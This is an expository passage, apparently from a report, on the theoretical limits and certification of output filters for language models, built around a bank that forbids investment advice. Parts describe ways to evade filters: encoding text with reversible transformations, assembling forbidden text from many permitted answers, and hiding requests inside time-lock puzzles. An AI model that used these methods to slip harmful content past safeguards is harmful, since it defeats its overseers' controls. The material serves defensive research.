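These problems seem to come from comparing characters, so a classifier that reads meaning should avoid them. It should recognize all 600 sentences about Halden Shipping as the same advice. It should also recognize a recommendation of a fund that opened last week, since the bank's rule is about recommendations and the classifier doesn't need to know the fund's name.

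When Ikeda and Ishikawa found the fault in Lita's memory, they checked its 184 notes about itself for repeats again, using other tests. One compared runs of three characters and found that 10.3% of the notes repeated an earlier one, or 1.1% at a stricter setting. They then asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether the second note in a pair added anything about Lita that the first didn't contain. This test counted 25.5% of the notes as repeats. The model could match a note about a washing machine with one about dumplings if both revealed the same trait, which a comparison of characters can't do.

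Some of the extra matches were probably wrong, and the model also missed real repeats. Two members of the research team independently judged 100 of the pairs and agreed with each other on 58. Among those 58, they agreed with only 7 of the model's 17 matches but with 39 of its 41 rejections. Because the model had rejected about 93% of all the pairs, even this low miss rate outweighed the false matches. Correcting for both kinds of error raised Ikeda and Ishikawa's estimate of the share of repeats from 25.5% to 37.5%, with a wide uncertainty range of 22.0% to 55.7%.

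Translating the instructions had a larger effect. Ikeda and Ishikawa had written GPT-4o's instructions in Japanese, the language of the notes. When they translated the instructions into English and resubmitted 398 unchanged pairs of notes, the share that the model called repeats fell from 5.8% to 0.3%, or from about 23 pairs to one. The two sets of verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, meaning they agreed hardly more than chance would predict.

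The wording of the question also mattered. Of the 15 most similar pairs, the model accepted all 15 as matches when asked whether they shared an underlying theme, six when asked about the trait behind each note, and one when instructed to answer no if the subjects differed. Developers who use a classifier with a written policy should therefore retest it after every edit to the policy. If the bank changed "recommend" to "suggest" for clarity, the classifier might make quite different decisions.

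The question here was unusually vague, and GPT-4o was not working as a safety classifier. The two human judges also agreed hardly better than chance (κ = 0.02). A classifier would probably be more consistent on a much clearer question, such as "Does this answer recommend a particular investment?" A bank that serves customers in several languages still has good reason to test the classifier in each language rather than assume that its English results carry over.

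New content is also a problem for classifiers, though a smaller one. A classifier learns from examples and does best on texts that resemble them. A new fund shouldn't cause much trouble, but a new way of giving advice might, such as a slang term for "buy" that only its users understand. Classifiers will probably miss more as texts become less like their examples, much as the DNA tools detected distant variants less often than close ones, although those tools compare sequences and don't read language.

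Biologists are trying to build a tool that predicts what a protein does and flags it if the function is dangerous, much as a classifier might judge text by its meaning. In principle, it would catch a dangerous protein that resembled nothing in the database. According to Wittmann and colleagues, early work has begun, but no such tool is ready for use. Most companies that make DNA still rely on comparison with known sequences, partly because it works well against the designs people can currently produce.

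Training a model on meaning does not guarantee that it will resist deliberate attack better than a word list. In a test by Bakulin and colleagues, the attack succeeded more often against the existing safeguards of all six models than against the word list. The comparison was not independent, because the researchers had built the list themselves.

Many services run both a list and a classifier and block an answer if either one flags it. If the list misses 9% of forbidden answers, the classifier misses 5%, and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.45%. But using both also blocks more permitted answers. If the two filters wrongly block 1.4% and 1% of permitted answers on their own, together they block about 2.4%.

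The two filters' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. An answer worded so oddly that it contains no listed phrase may also be unlike anything the classifier saw in training, in which case both filters miss it. The share that gets past both is then between 0.45% and 5%, and the bank has to run both filters on the same set of forbidden answers to measure it. An adversary makes this worse, because he can keep rewording his request until an answer gets past both filters.

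## Can any filter enforce a restriction on meaning exactly?

Searching for listed phrases is exact only for those phrases, and a classifier that judges meaning is sometimes wrong. The bank in the example would like a filter that judges meaning with no misses and no false alarms. Three proofs show that no such filter can exist for some rules. They concern what an algorithm can work out, what can be hidden in an output from everyone except its intended reader, and how much computation a filter can use. It is still an open question whether the proofs' assumptions fit real models and rules.

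### When an exact filter exists

Amer and colleagues start with a model that can produce every finite text, given the right prompt and random draws. They call such a model full. A model with no length limit that repeats any text on request would be full, for example. Their main theorem, in a preprint dated November 2026, has two parts:

- An exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always correctly determines whether an output is forbidden.
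- If the policy is undecidable, every filter gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. Every sound filter blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and every permissive filter passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

The preprint is an early version, but the proof is short enough to check by hand. If an algorithm decides the policy, a filter can run it on each output. Conversely, suppose F(u, w) is an exact filter that takes the prompt u and the output w. To check whether a text w is forbidden, an algorithm can run the model on each pair of a prompt and a seed, in a fixed order, until one produces w. This search always ends because the model is full. The algorithm then runs F on that prompt and w. Because F is exact, its answer is correct, so the algorithm decides the policy. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but decidability only requires that the algorithm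 eventually finish.

An undecidable policy has no exact filter. If a filter for such a policy were wrong about only 12 outputs, someone could add a table of 12 corrections and get an exact filter, which is impossible. The same holds for any finite number, so every filter for the policy must be wrong about infinitely many outputs. These mistakes are all false alarms if the filter is sound, since a sound filter has no misses, and all misses if it is permissive.

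The result still holds if the filter is itself a language model or makes random choices. Any randomized filter that always finishes is wrong at least half the time on some output. Whether an exact filter exists for a full model depends only on whether the policy is decidable.

### Rules about what a program does

The clearest examples are rules about computer programs. Cohen (1984) asked in *Cure of Computer Viruses* if a detector could correctly determine whether any given program is a virus, meaning one that infects other programs. If such a detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict. If the detector classifies it as a virus, the program infects nothing and so isn't a virus. If the detector classifies it as harmless, the program infects others. The detector is wrong either way, so no perfect detector can exist.

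Alan Turing had used a similar contradiction in the 1930s to show that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others don't.

Suppose the bank's assistant also writes small programs for customers, and the bank forbids any program that places an order on a stock exchange. Take any program M and build a new one from it:

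```
1. Run M and wait for it to finish. Do nothing else meanwhile.
2. Place an order for 100 shares in Halden Shipping.
```

The new program places an order if and only if M finishes. A filter that could always determine whether a program places an order could therefore determine whether M finishes, for any M, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general version of the proof, in which placing an order can be replaced by any behavior that the rule treats differently from doing nothing.

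M could be a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and finishes when it finds one. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to prove that no such number exists. A filter might still classify the new program correctly by luck, because each program has a right answer that someone could build into a filter. The proof rules out a filter that is right for every M.

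Rice's theorem is about the results that programs return, but a program can do harm without returning a result. Amer and colleagues therefore restate the theorem for the actions a program performs while it runs. They also find that a computer could work through all programs and eventually list every harmful one, but no computer could list every harmless one without also listing some harmful ones. The bank could confirm that a program places an order by running it in a sealed test system and waiting for the order, but if the program is harmless, the wait may never end.

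This also limits what training can do without a filter. If a model writes only harmless programs, there are infinitely many harmless programs it can never write.

Glukhov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to filters on language models in 2023. A policy for all texts has to cover texts that are programs, so if no algorithm can decide the policy for programs, none can decide it for all texts. In *Position*, a later version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) conclude more broadly that censoring text by its meaning is an undecidable problem. Their proof supports a narrower conclusion. It covers only policies that judge programs by their behavior, and leaves open whether an algorithm could recognize every ordinary sentence that recommends a share.

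A rule about investment advice could still run into the halting problem. The assistant might write "Buy whichever share this program prints", followed by a program that may never finish. If the bank's policy forbids only answers that lead the customer to a particular share, deciding whether to block this one requires working out what the program does. The bank can avoid the problem, and lose almost nothing, by also forbidding any advice that leaves the choice of share to a program.

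Rules about truth can also be undecidable. Suppose a policy forbids every false statement of arithmetic that uses addition and multiplication, and permits every true one. Amer and colleagues show from Kurt Gödel's work that no algorithm can decide this policy or even list all the forbidden statements. If the statements use only addition, however, an algorithm can decide the policy, so an exact filter exists.

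The bank's rule mostly concerns what an answer leads a customer to do. Amer and colleagues also show that no algorithm can pick out all the messages that lead to a harmful action, if the recipient carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No customer behaves like this, and they point out that the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used the same mathematics to make a much wider claim. They argued that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary machine will harm people, and that a superintelligent machine therefore can't be contained. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, so it isn't necessarily impossible to decide whether a machine is contained or moral. The bank therefore can't assume that a policy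 is undecidable just because it uses a word such as "harmful" or "recommends". Someone has to define the policy and then prove that it is undecidable.

### Content that only the recipient can read

Real models have a maximum output length, and the halting argument needs unlimited lengths. Glukhov and colleagues wanted a result that also holds for short outputs. It relies on their condition that a ban on a text also covers any reversible transformation that the recipient can undo. They make three further assumptions:

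- The filter checks only the output and not the prompt.
- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes.
- The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can undo.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the policy must permit every output or none.

Two example sentences illustrate the proof. Suppose the bank's policy forbids "You should buy Halden Shipping" and permits "Our branches close at five". Let g be the transformation that swaps these two sentences and leaves all other text unchanged. It is reversible, because applying it twice restores the original. When the filter receives the sentence about branches, the model may have written the recommendation and then applied g. A customer who knows g can recover the recommendation, so the filter has to block the sentence. The same reasoning works for any other permitted text, so the filter has to block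 everything unless the policy forbids nothing.

This conclusion is strong but depends heavily on its assumptions. To use the code in the proof, the customer must already know the forbidden sentence, so he would learn only whether the model meant it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real users don't usually know which outputs a filter permits, so users would need a general method such as encryption. Encrypted text usually looks strange, and a filter can block strange text, though with some false alarms.

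The model also has to apply the transformation correctly. In the 2023 version of their paper, Glukhov and colleagues note that models often made mistakes even in arithmetic, but that a model with a tool for running code could apply it correctly.

The proof doesn't cover a filter that also checks the prompt, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Such a filter may find the request to use a code and reject it. But a user can describe a transformation with a program, and then the filter has to work out what the program does, which Rice's theorem shows no algorithm can do for every program.

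The theorem is also compatible with the fact that any policy for texts of limited length is decidable, because the two results use different kinds of policy. Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a fixed set of texts, so "Our branches close at five" is permitted whoever reads it. Glukhov and colleagues allow a policy to forbid the same sentence for one reader and permit it for another.

The right definition for a rule depends on whom the rule protects. The bank mainly wants to keep customers from acting on bad advice. A customer who has arranged a secret code with the assistant knows that he is getting around the bank's rule, so the bank might reasonably decide not to worry about him. A company that wants to keep weapon designs from criminals has to worry about users who arrange such codes, so the theorem matters much more to it.

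### Forbidden wholes from permitted parts

A customer can also put a forbidden text together from several permitted answers, as with the three separate statements about Halden Shipping in the previous section. Glukhov and colleagues call requests of this kind mosaic prompts. They write the forbidden text as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where e₁ to eₙ are permitted pieces and S is the structure that joins them. Malicious software, for example, may consist of functions that all have ordinary uses. A filter that checks each function separately has no reason to block any of them. If the user asks for each one in a new conversation, under a different account or from a different company's model, no single filter sees them all.

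Glukhov and colleagues then consider the strictest useful filter, which permits only two answers. A model that follows the user's instructions can use one answer for 0 and the other for 1 to reveal any text one bit at a time. "You should buy Halden Shipping." has 31 characters, or 248 bits at eight bits per character, so the customer could get the whole sentence from 248 permitted answers. A filter that checks only outputs would have to permit only one answer to prevent this.

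This argument applies to any output filter, including a phrase list, because it doesn't depend on how the filter decides what to block. The bank's list can guarantee that no answer contains a listed phrase, but a customer could still assemble one from several answers. The bank can make this harder by also filtering prompts, since the customer has to tell the model what the two answers stand for.

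A larger limitation is that the user must already know the structure S. A model will readily supply all 26 letters of the alphabet, and every forbidden English text consists mostly of those letters, but they don't help someone who doesn't already know the text. The method is most useful to people who understand how the parts fit together but can't easily make the parts themselves, such as a programmer who knows the design of a piece of malicious software. Glukhov and colleagues point out that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fiction, in which several robots each do something that seems innocent and together poison a person.

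### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter that exists in theory may still be too slow to use. Filters usually have less computing power than the model they protect, because a large filter would add cost and delay. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove limits on such filters in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. Their example is Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models.

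*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, gives another reason for assuming that the filter is weaker than the model. If the filter were as capable as the model, a company could use the filter in place of the model, and would then need a way to make sure the filter was safe.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. The best-known version comes from a 1996 paper by Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner. The sender multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and then publishes n, a starting number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

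r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. To find it, the solver squares r, keeps the remainder, squares that, and so on, t times. Extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The sender, however, knows p and q and can take a shortcut. She first calculates e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1), and then r^e mod n gives the same solution.

For example, let p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n = 55. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16, so the solution is 16. The sender calculates that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 40, and that 2²⁴ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 55. Anyone can factor 55, so a real puzzle uses primes with hundreds of digits. If t is a trillion, the solver has to do a trillion squarings, while the sender needs only a few thousand multiplications.

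Ball and colleagues use a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking prompt. They encrypt the request using the puzzle's solution as the key, and they design both the puzzle and the encrypted request to look like random bits. A language model uses random bits to choose its words, so an attacker can run a model that writes innocent prompts and give it these bits instead of truly random ones. The resulting prompt might read like a question about savings accounts.

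The model that receives the prompt recovers the bits that produced it, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than this model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem is that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model for which this works. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it. The attacker and the model don't need to share a secret, so any user could send such a prompt. Ball and colleagues show that if they do share one, the method defeats every filter with a realistic amount of computing power, including filters more powerful than the model.

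A filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them can also fail. Ball and colleagues prove this using watermarks, which are statistical patterns hidden in the text a model writes. If a watermark can survive the filter's edits, so can a harmful request.

Ball and colleagues prove that an output filter can also fail, even though it gets the answer as well as the prompt. For every harmless model M, they construct another model M′ that is about as fast and locks harmful content inside its answers. M′ can lock the content quickly because it uses the sender's shortcut. They set the number of steps needed to unlock it so high that no efficient filter can distinguish the answers of M′ from those of M, even if the filter has more computing power than M′. Whether an answer is harmful depends on a measure of its eventual effect on the world, and neither the model nor the filter has access to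 this measure.

The high number of steps makes the theorem stronger but less relevant in practice. If no efficient filter can unlock the content, no reader with similar resources can either, so the content is unlikely to harm anyone soon. With an easier puzzle, a determined reader could unlock the content, but so could a filter given as much time. The practical lesson, which Ball and colleagues also draw, is therefore narrower. An output filter can fail when it has less computing power than whoever receives the output.

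In small-scale tests of two real safety classifiers, many known harmful requests got past them.

### How far the results reach

The three impossibility results depend on different assumptions, so a change in the setting can make one stop applying without affecting the others. The table shows which results still apply after each change.

| Change in the setting | Undecidable policies | Secret transformations | Time-lock puzzles |
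|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs have a maximum length | no | yes | yes, if the puzzle fits |
| The filter also checks the prompt | yes | no | yes |
| The filter can take as long as it needs | yes | yes | no |
| The filter may block any number of permitted outputs | no | no | no |

#### Outputs of limited length

The theorem about full models doesn't strictly apply to any real service, because every real service limits the length of its answers. A length limit makes the number of possible outputs finite, so a complete table of the forbidden ones is an exact filter, even if the policy is undecidable for texts of unlimited length.

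Such a table would be far too large to build, even for texts of twenty tokens, and someone would have to work out the right verdict for each text. Amer and colleagues show that if the general policy is undecidable, no single method can produce a correct filter for every length limit. If such a method existed, anyone could decide whether a text was forbidden by using the method to produce a filter for texts of that length and then running the filter.

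Amer and colleagues do not claim, and their result does not show, that an exact filter for a particular limit requires a lot of computation or is hard to find. Glukhov and colleagues think the difficulty remains in practice. They point to malware detection, where programmers have struggled for decades to predict what programs will do, even though all real computers have limited memory.

The halting argument also doesn't require a full model. The model only needs to be able to write the two-step programs in the proof, for every M. So showing that a model never produces certain kinds of nonsense isn't enough to exempt it from the argument.

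#### Mistakes that almost never happen

The theorem implies that a filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, but it doesn't establish how often they happen. They could all be on texts that no customer will ever receive.

Amer and colleagues prove that for every policy, including undecidable ones, a filter's average error can be made as small as anyone likes. Suppose the bank knows how likely each answer is and wants fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 answers. It can choose a finite set of answers that make up more than 99.9% of what the assistant writes. The filter passes the permitted answers in this set and blocks everything else. It has no misses, because it passes only permitted answers, and its false alarms are limited to answers outside the set, which occur less than 0.1% of the time.

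An allowlist permits only a set of answers approved in advance. It would suit an assistant that repeats the same few thousand answers, since employees could check them all. But a language model rarely words a long answer the same way twice, so its allowlist would have to be enormous. And if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can correctly check every possible set of answers.

#### Filters that accept false alarms

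If the bank accepts false alarms, it can have a sound filter for its rule about programs that place orders. The simplest one blocks every answer that contains a program. This includes infinitely many harmless programs, but most bank customers don't need the assistant to write any. A company that sells a programming assistant could not use this filter, but it could permit only programs that come with a proof of safety or belong to a few simple types it knows how to check.

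Cohen considered a similar compromise in 1984, although his would also miss some viruses. He suggested reporting activity that is rare in normal use once it passes a threshold, even though this would flag some harmless programs. He also pointed out that any particular virus can be detected, but any particular detector can be evaded. For example, changing the marker in a virus's first line evades a detector that looks for that marker, much as rewording a phrase evades a phrase list.

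Antivirus software became useful even though perfect virus detection is impossible. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends looking for solutions that work well in practice.

False alarms can do serious harm, however. Amer and colleagues warn that a filter may block a warning or a remedy that someone needs, and that the user won't know what is missing. The theorem doesn't show whether any of the answers a sound filter blocks are valuable, so the bank would need to look at what its filter blocks to find out.

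#### Models built for a proof

The model in Ball and colleagues' proof works out which random bits produced each prompt and checks whether those bits contain a puzzle. Ball and colleagues concede that this behavior is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

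How much the contrived model matters depends on who runs the filter. An outside body that has to filter any company's model without seeing how it works can't rule out a model like this one, but a bank that has trained its own assistant has much less reason to suspect that it solves hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources put into safety must match or exceed those put into capability. This goes further than their theorem, which shows only that weak filters fail for some models.

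### Would it help if the model always halted?

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that models can have guaranteed behavior despite Rice's theorem, under which no method can check every possible program. A developer can instead build a model from parts with known properties. One property they want to guarantee is that the model always halts.

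An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations on each input. If the input has L bits, a tester could in principle run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and check every output. Whether the network always obeys the restriction is therefore decidable, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this test is impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

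They therefore propose a judge, a program that checks each output as the model produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system sends a standard answer that the judge accepts, so the system only sends outputs the judge accepts.

This judge is a filter, so it can enforce a policy exactly only if it can decide whether each output the model can produce complies. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has written a judge that correctly represents what people want, and they admit that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. Making the model halt doesn't guarantee that the judge can decide every case. The bank's assistant may finish every answer in a few seconds and still write the two-step program about Halden Shipping, which might run forever on the customer's computer.

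The system around a model may also fail to halt. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, discuss agents, which are systems that call a model repeatedly. Every call can finish while the agent as a whole runs forever. They propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, and suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰, which would take a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second about two weeks. They stress that halting only makes it possible to determine whether a system is aligned with what people want, and that a system that halts can still be misaligned.

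Restricting the programs that the model writes would help more with rules about programs. Amer and colleagues show that if every program stops within a number of steps that can be calculated from the program's text, the filter can run each program and check what it does. For example, the bank could let its assistant write only spreadsheet formulas without loops. The restriction has to limit what the programs can compute. If the bank required a certain layout or programming language but still allowed any computation, the assistant could write the two-step program in the approved format, and the halting problem would arise again.

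## What can be proved about the outputs of a language model?

The impossibility results in the previous section concern filters that have to be right about every output. A bank that can live with a tiny risk might accept a weaker guarantee, which is that for every prompt x,

P(the answer is forbidden | x) ≤ ε,

where ε is a very small number that the bank chooses. Two recent methods each prove part of this. Domain certification takes one forbidden answer at a time and limits its probability under every possible prompt. A program called BEAVER takes one prompt at a time and limits the total probability of all the forbidden answers to it, provided that the answers are short and a program can recognize the forbidden ones.

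### One answer, every prompt

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) want to keep an assistant on one subject. Their example is a health chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud until the user adds a string of odd characters to the request. They call the texts that the chatbot should write its target domain. They put a text outside this domain in the forbidden set F if somebody might want to extract it or if it could do harm. Advice on tax fraud belongs in F, while "The sky is blue" repeated three times doesn't. A love poem could be put in F or left out, because it harms nobody but the company running the chatbot pays for the computing.

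Let L(y | x) be the probability that the model L answers the prompt x with exactly the text y. The paper defines two guarantees:

- An atomic certificate for a text y is a number ε_y such that L(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.
- A domain certificate for F is a single number ε such that L(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every text y in F.

"Every prompt" includes prompts from attack methods that nobody has invented yet. Every model has a certificate with ε = 1, since no probability is higher than 1, so a certificate is useful only if ε is small. An ordinary model probably has no certificate with a small ε, because a user can type a text and ask the model to repeat it.

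Emde and colleagues therefore add a filter, which they call VALID. It uses a second, much smaller model, the guide G, which they train only on texts from the target domain. G(y) is the probability that the guide writes y without receiving any prompt. VALID works as follows:

1. The main model draws an answer y to the prompt x. Let N be the number of tokens in y.
2. The program computes log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)). If the result is at most kN, the user gets y.
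3. Otherwise the program discards y and the main model draws again, up to T times in all.
4. If no draw passes the test, the program abstains.

The company chooses k and T. Averaged over the answer, the main model may give each token up to 2^k times the probability that the guide gives it. The limit on the ratio for the whole answer has to grow with N because that ratio is the product of the ratios for each token. Suppose the main model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1. If the answer is on topic, the guide might give each token 0.05, and the ratio for the whole answer is 2^N. If the answer is off topic, the guide might give each token 0.01, and the ratio is 10^N. A k between 1 and 3.3 allows the on-topic answer and rejects the off-topic one at any length, but a fixed limit on the whole ratio would reject the on-topic answer once it was long enough.

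Call the combined system M. Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt x,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The proof has two cases. If y fails the test, M never sends it, so its probability is zero. If y passes, L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so the main model produces y with at most this probability in any one draw. There are at most T draws, so the probability that M sends y is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

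The prompt appears only on the left of the formula, so the same bound holds for every prompt. The guide receives no prompt, so nothing a user types can change G(y). If a prompt makes the main model very likely to write y, the ratio exceeds the limit and the program discards the answer. Emde and colleagues give the example "The cow drinks milk". If a user asks the main model to repeat that sentence, the model is very likely to write it, so the filter may well block it. If the user asks which animal drinks milk, the sentence is less likely and has a better chance of passing. An attacker therefore has to look for a prompt that makes the forbidden text improbable enough to pass, and even with the best such prompt, the probability that the system outputs that text can't exceed the bound.

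Suppose the bank trains a guide on its approved answers about accounts and mortgages and sets k = 4 and T = 1. The bound for a 20-token answer is then 2⁸⁰ · G(y).

| Guide's average probability per token | G(y) | Bound on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁸ (1 in 256) | 2⁻¹⁶⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 2⁻⁵ (1 in 32) | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million |
| 2⁻³ (1 in 8) | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2²⁰, which is above 1 and restricts nothing |

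With k = 4, the bound is below 1 only if the guide's average probability (a geometric mean) is below 2⁻⁴, or 1 in 16. Below that average, longer answers have tighter bounds.

### Where paraphrase returns

Each bound applies to one exact string. A customer who wants help with tax fraud doesn't care which of many wordings he gets, so the bank needs to know the total probability of all of them. If the forbidden texts are y₁, y₂ and so on, their bounds add up to

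ε_y₁ + ε_y₂ + …

For a few hundred paraphrases at 2⁻⁸⁰ each, the total is still negligible. It reaches 1 at 2⁸⁰ paraphrases, which is the number of 20-token texts with 16 choices for each token. Most of these texts would be nonsense, but nobody can count the ones that aren't. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that F is too large to sum over and too hard to describe precisely.

With the bank's settings, the bounds on all the forbidden 20-token answers add up to 2⁸⁰ times the probability that the guide, writing on its own, produces one of them. To keep the total below one in a million, that probability has to be below about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A guide that has learned only from approved answers might meet this condition, but the bank couldn't check it by sampling, because even 2¹⁰⁰ texts would barely be enough.

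In practice, Emde and colleagues replace F with a finite collection of off-topic texts and report the largest bound for any text in it. This bound provably holds for every text in the collection, but for other forbidden texts it is an estimate, and a good one only if the collection resembles them. The bank could compute the atomic certificate of any new text, but it would have to think of the text first, as with a blocklist.

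A company's choice of ε should depend on how many texts it forbids. The paper considers a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one answer from the forbidden collection per year, and recommends an ε of about 10⁻⁹. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so that value is right for a single forbidden text. If the collection contains 10,000 texts and each has a bound of 10⁻⁹, the total bound is 10⁻⁵ per request, which allows about 3,000 forbidden answers a year. To keep to one a year, the company would have to divide ε by the number of texts.

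### What certification costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains.

| Target domain | Main model | Size of the guide | Off-topic test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, Bible verses and others |
| News about computer science | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | The same, plus news on other subjects |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions |

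When k was set so that the filter wrongly rejected 10% of the on-topic texts, 95% of the off-topic test texts in all three domains had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. The system therefore has less than a one in ten billion chance of producing any particular one of those texts, whatever the user types.

A smaller k gives tighter bounds but rejects more good answers. The k that best separated the medical texts from the others rejected 99% of the off-topic texts and only 1% of the on-topic ones. A domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ required a false-rejection rate of 15%. Allowing more draws reduces false rejections, since a later answer may pass after one fails. Five draws roughly halved false rejections at many settings and raised the bound only fivefold.

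Emde and colleagues measured how much medical ability the filtered system keeps using PubMedQA, a set of research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. The main model alone scored 73.4%. With the filter, they counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right answer and the filter also accepted the test's full written answer. The score fell to 66.7% with a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰, so the tighter certificate eliminated about a third of the correct answers. They tested the filter on reference answers rather than the model's own, so a real service could do better or worse.

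On the medical and related science questions of MMLU, a general test of knowledge, the score was 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Even at ε = 1, which guarantees nothing, it was only 37.1%. One likely reason is that the guide was trained on questions about research papers, while these questions include high school chemistry and psychology. If a bank trained its guide on a narrow set of answers, its filter could reject good answers about anything else.

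Small models trained on one subject aren't very capable, which is why the guide isn't used alone, even though it wasn't trained on forbidden subjects. In a toy task that involved sorting numbers, a model trained in the guide's way produced a valid result 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for a larger general model.

### Why VALID would not enforce the bank's rule

A guide can detect that a text is about banking without detecting the advice in it. Emde and colleagues warn that it may not distinguish sentences with similar wording but opposite meanings, so VALID probably can't align a model and can only "shush" it. For example, "You should buy Halden Shipping" and "You should not buy Halden Shipping" differ by one word. If the approved answers include "I can't tell you whether you should buy Halden Shipping", the guide may well give the recommendation to buy a fairly high probability,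 and the bound could rise above 1.

VALID could therefore keep the bank's assistant from writing poetry or explaining how to make a weapon. The rule against recommending investments is harder to enforce, because the forbidden answers are about the same subject as the permitted ones.

The guide also does not receive the prompt, so it cannot distinguish a good short answer from a bad one with the same wording. For example, "Once a year" is a good answer when a tax assistant is asked how often to file a tax return, but not when it is asked how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. They left out of their own medical tests answers of fewer than ten tokens, many of which could have belonged to either domain.

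A user might also get the main model to begin its answer with a string that makes the guide assign a high probability to what follows. Emde and colleagues consider this difficult, because the user can't see the guide's calculations and the guide has never learned the dangerous content. The theorem still holds for the resulting text, but the bound could be too high to be useful.

### One prompt, every answer

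*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) fixes the prompt and considers all the answers the model could give. BEAVER is a verifier that a developer runs before releasing a model. It leaves the model unchanged, so its results apply to open-weight models, whose users can remove any filter.

The developer has to supply an oracle, a deterministic test that passes or fails a complete answer. The oracle can be a word search or a learned classifier. BEAVER's proofs cover only the oracle's results, not whether those results match what people mean by "harmful". Because the oracle always returns a result, the problem of undecidable rules doesn't arise.

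BEAVER calculates limits on P, the probability that the model's answer to a prompt passes the oracle. It stores the answers it has explored in a tree called a token trie. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds one token. The probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities on the way there. The points where the branches currently end make up the frontier. Some are finished answers that the oracle has passed or failed. The rest are unresolved, either because the answer is unfinished or because the oracle hasn't checked it yet. The probabilities on the frontier always add up to 1, so

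lower bound on P = probability of the answers that passed,

upper bound on P = lower bound + probability of everything unresolved.

Suppose the bank tests the prompt "Is Halden Shipping a good buy?" and uses its two-entry blocklist, "you should buy" and "strong buy", as the oracle. After some exploration, the frontier might look like this:

| End of branch | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't advise you on that." | 0.40 | passed |
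| "Halden is a bargain at this price." | 0.30 | passed |
| "Yes, it's a strong buy." | 0.12 | failed |
| "It depends", unfinished | 0.10 | unresolved |
| All other beginnings | 0.08 | unresolved |

The answers that passed have a total probability of 0.70, and the unresolved ones have 0.18, so P is between 0.70 and 0.88. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the upper bound is below a chosen threshold, safe if the lower bound is at or above it, and open otherwise. At their threshold of 0.9, this prompt is risky. Even if every unresolved answer passed, the model would still produce a listed phrase at least 12% of the time.

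The second row is a recommendation, but it passes because it contains neither listed phrase. If the model gave that answer 95% of the time, BEAVER could correctly certify the prompt as safe.

### Searching the most probable answers first

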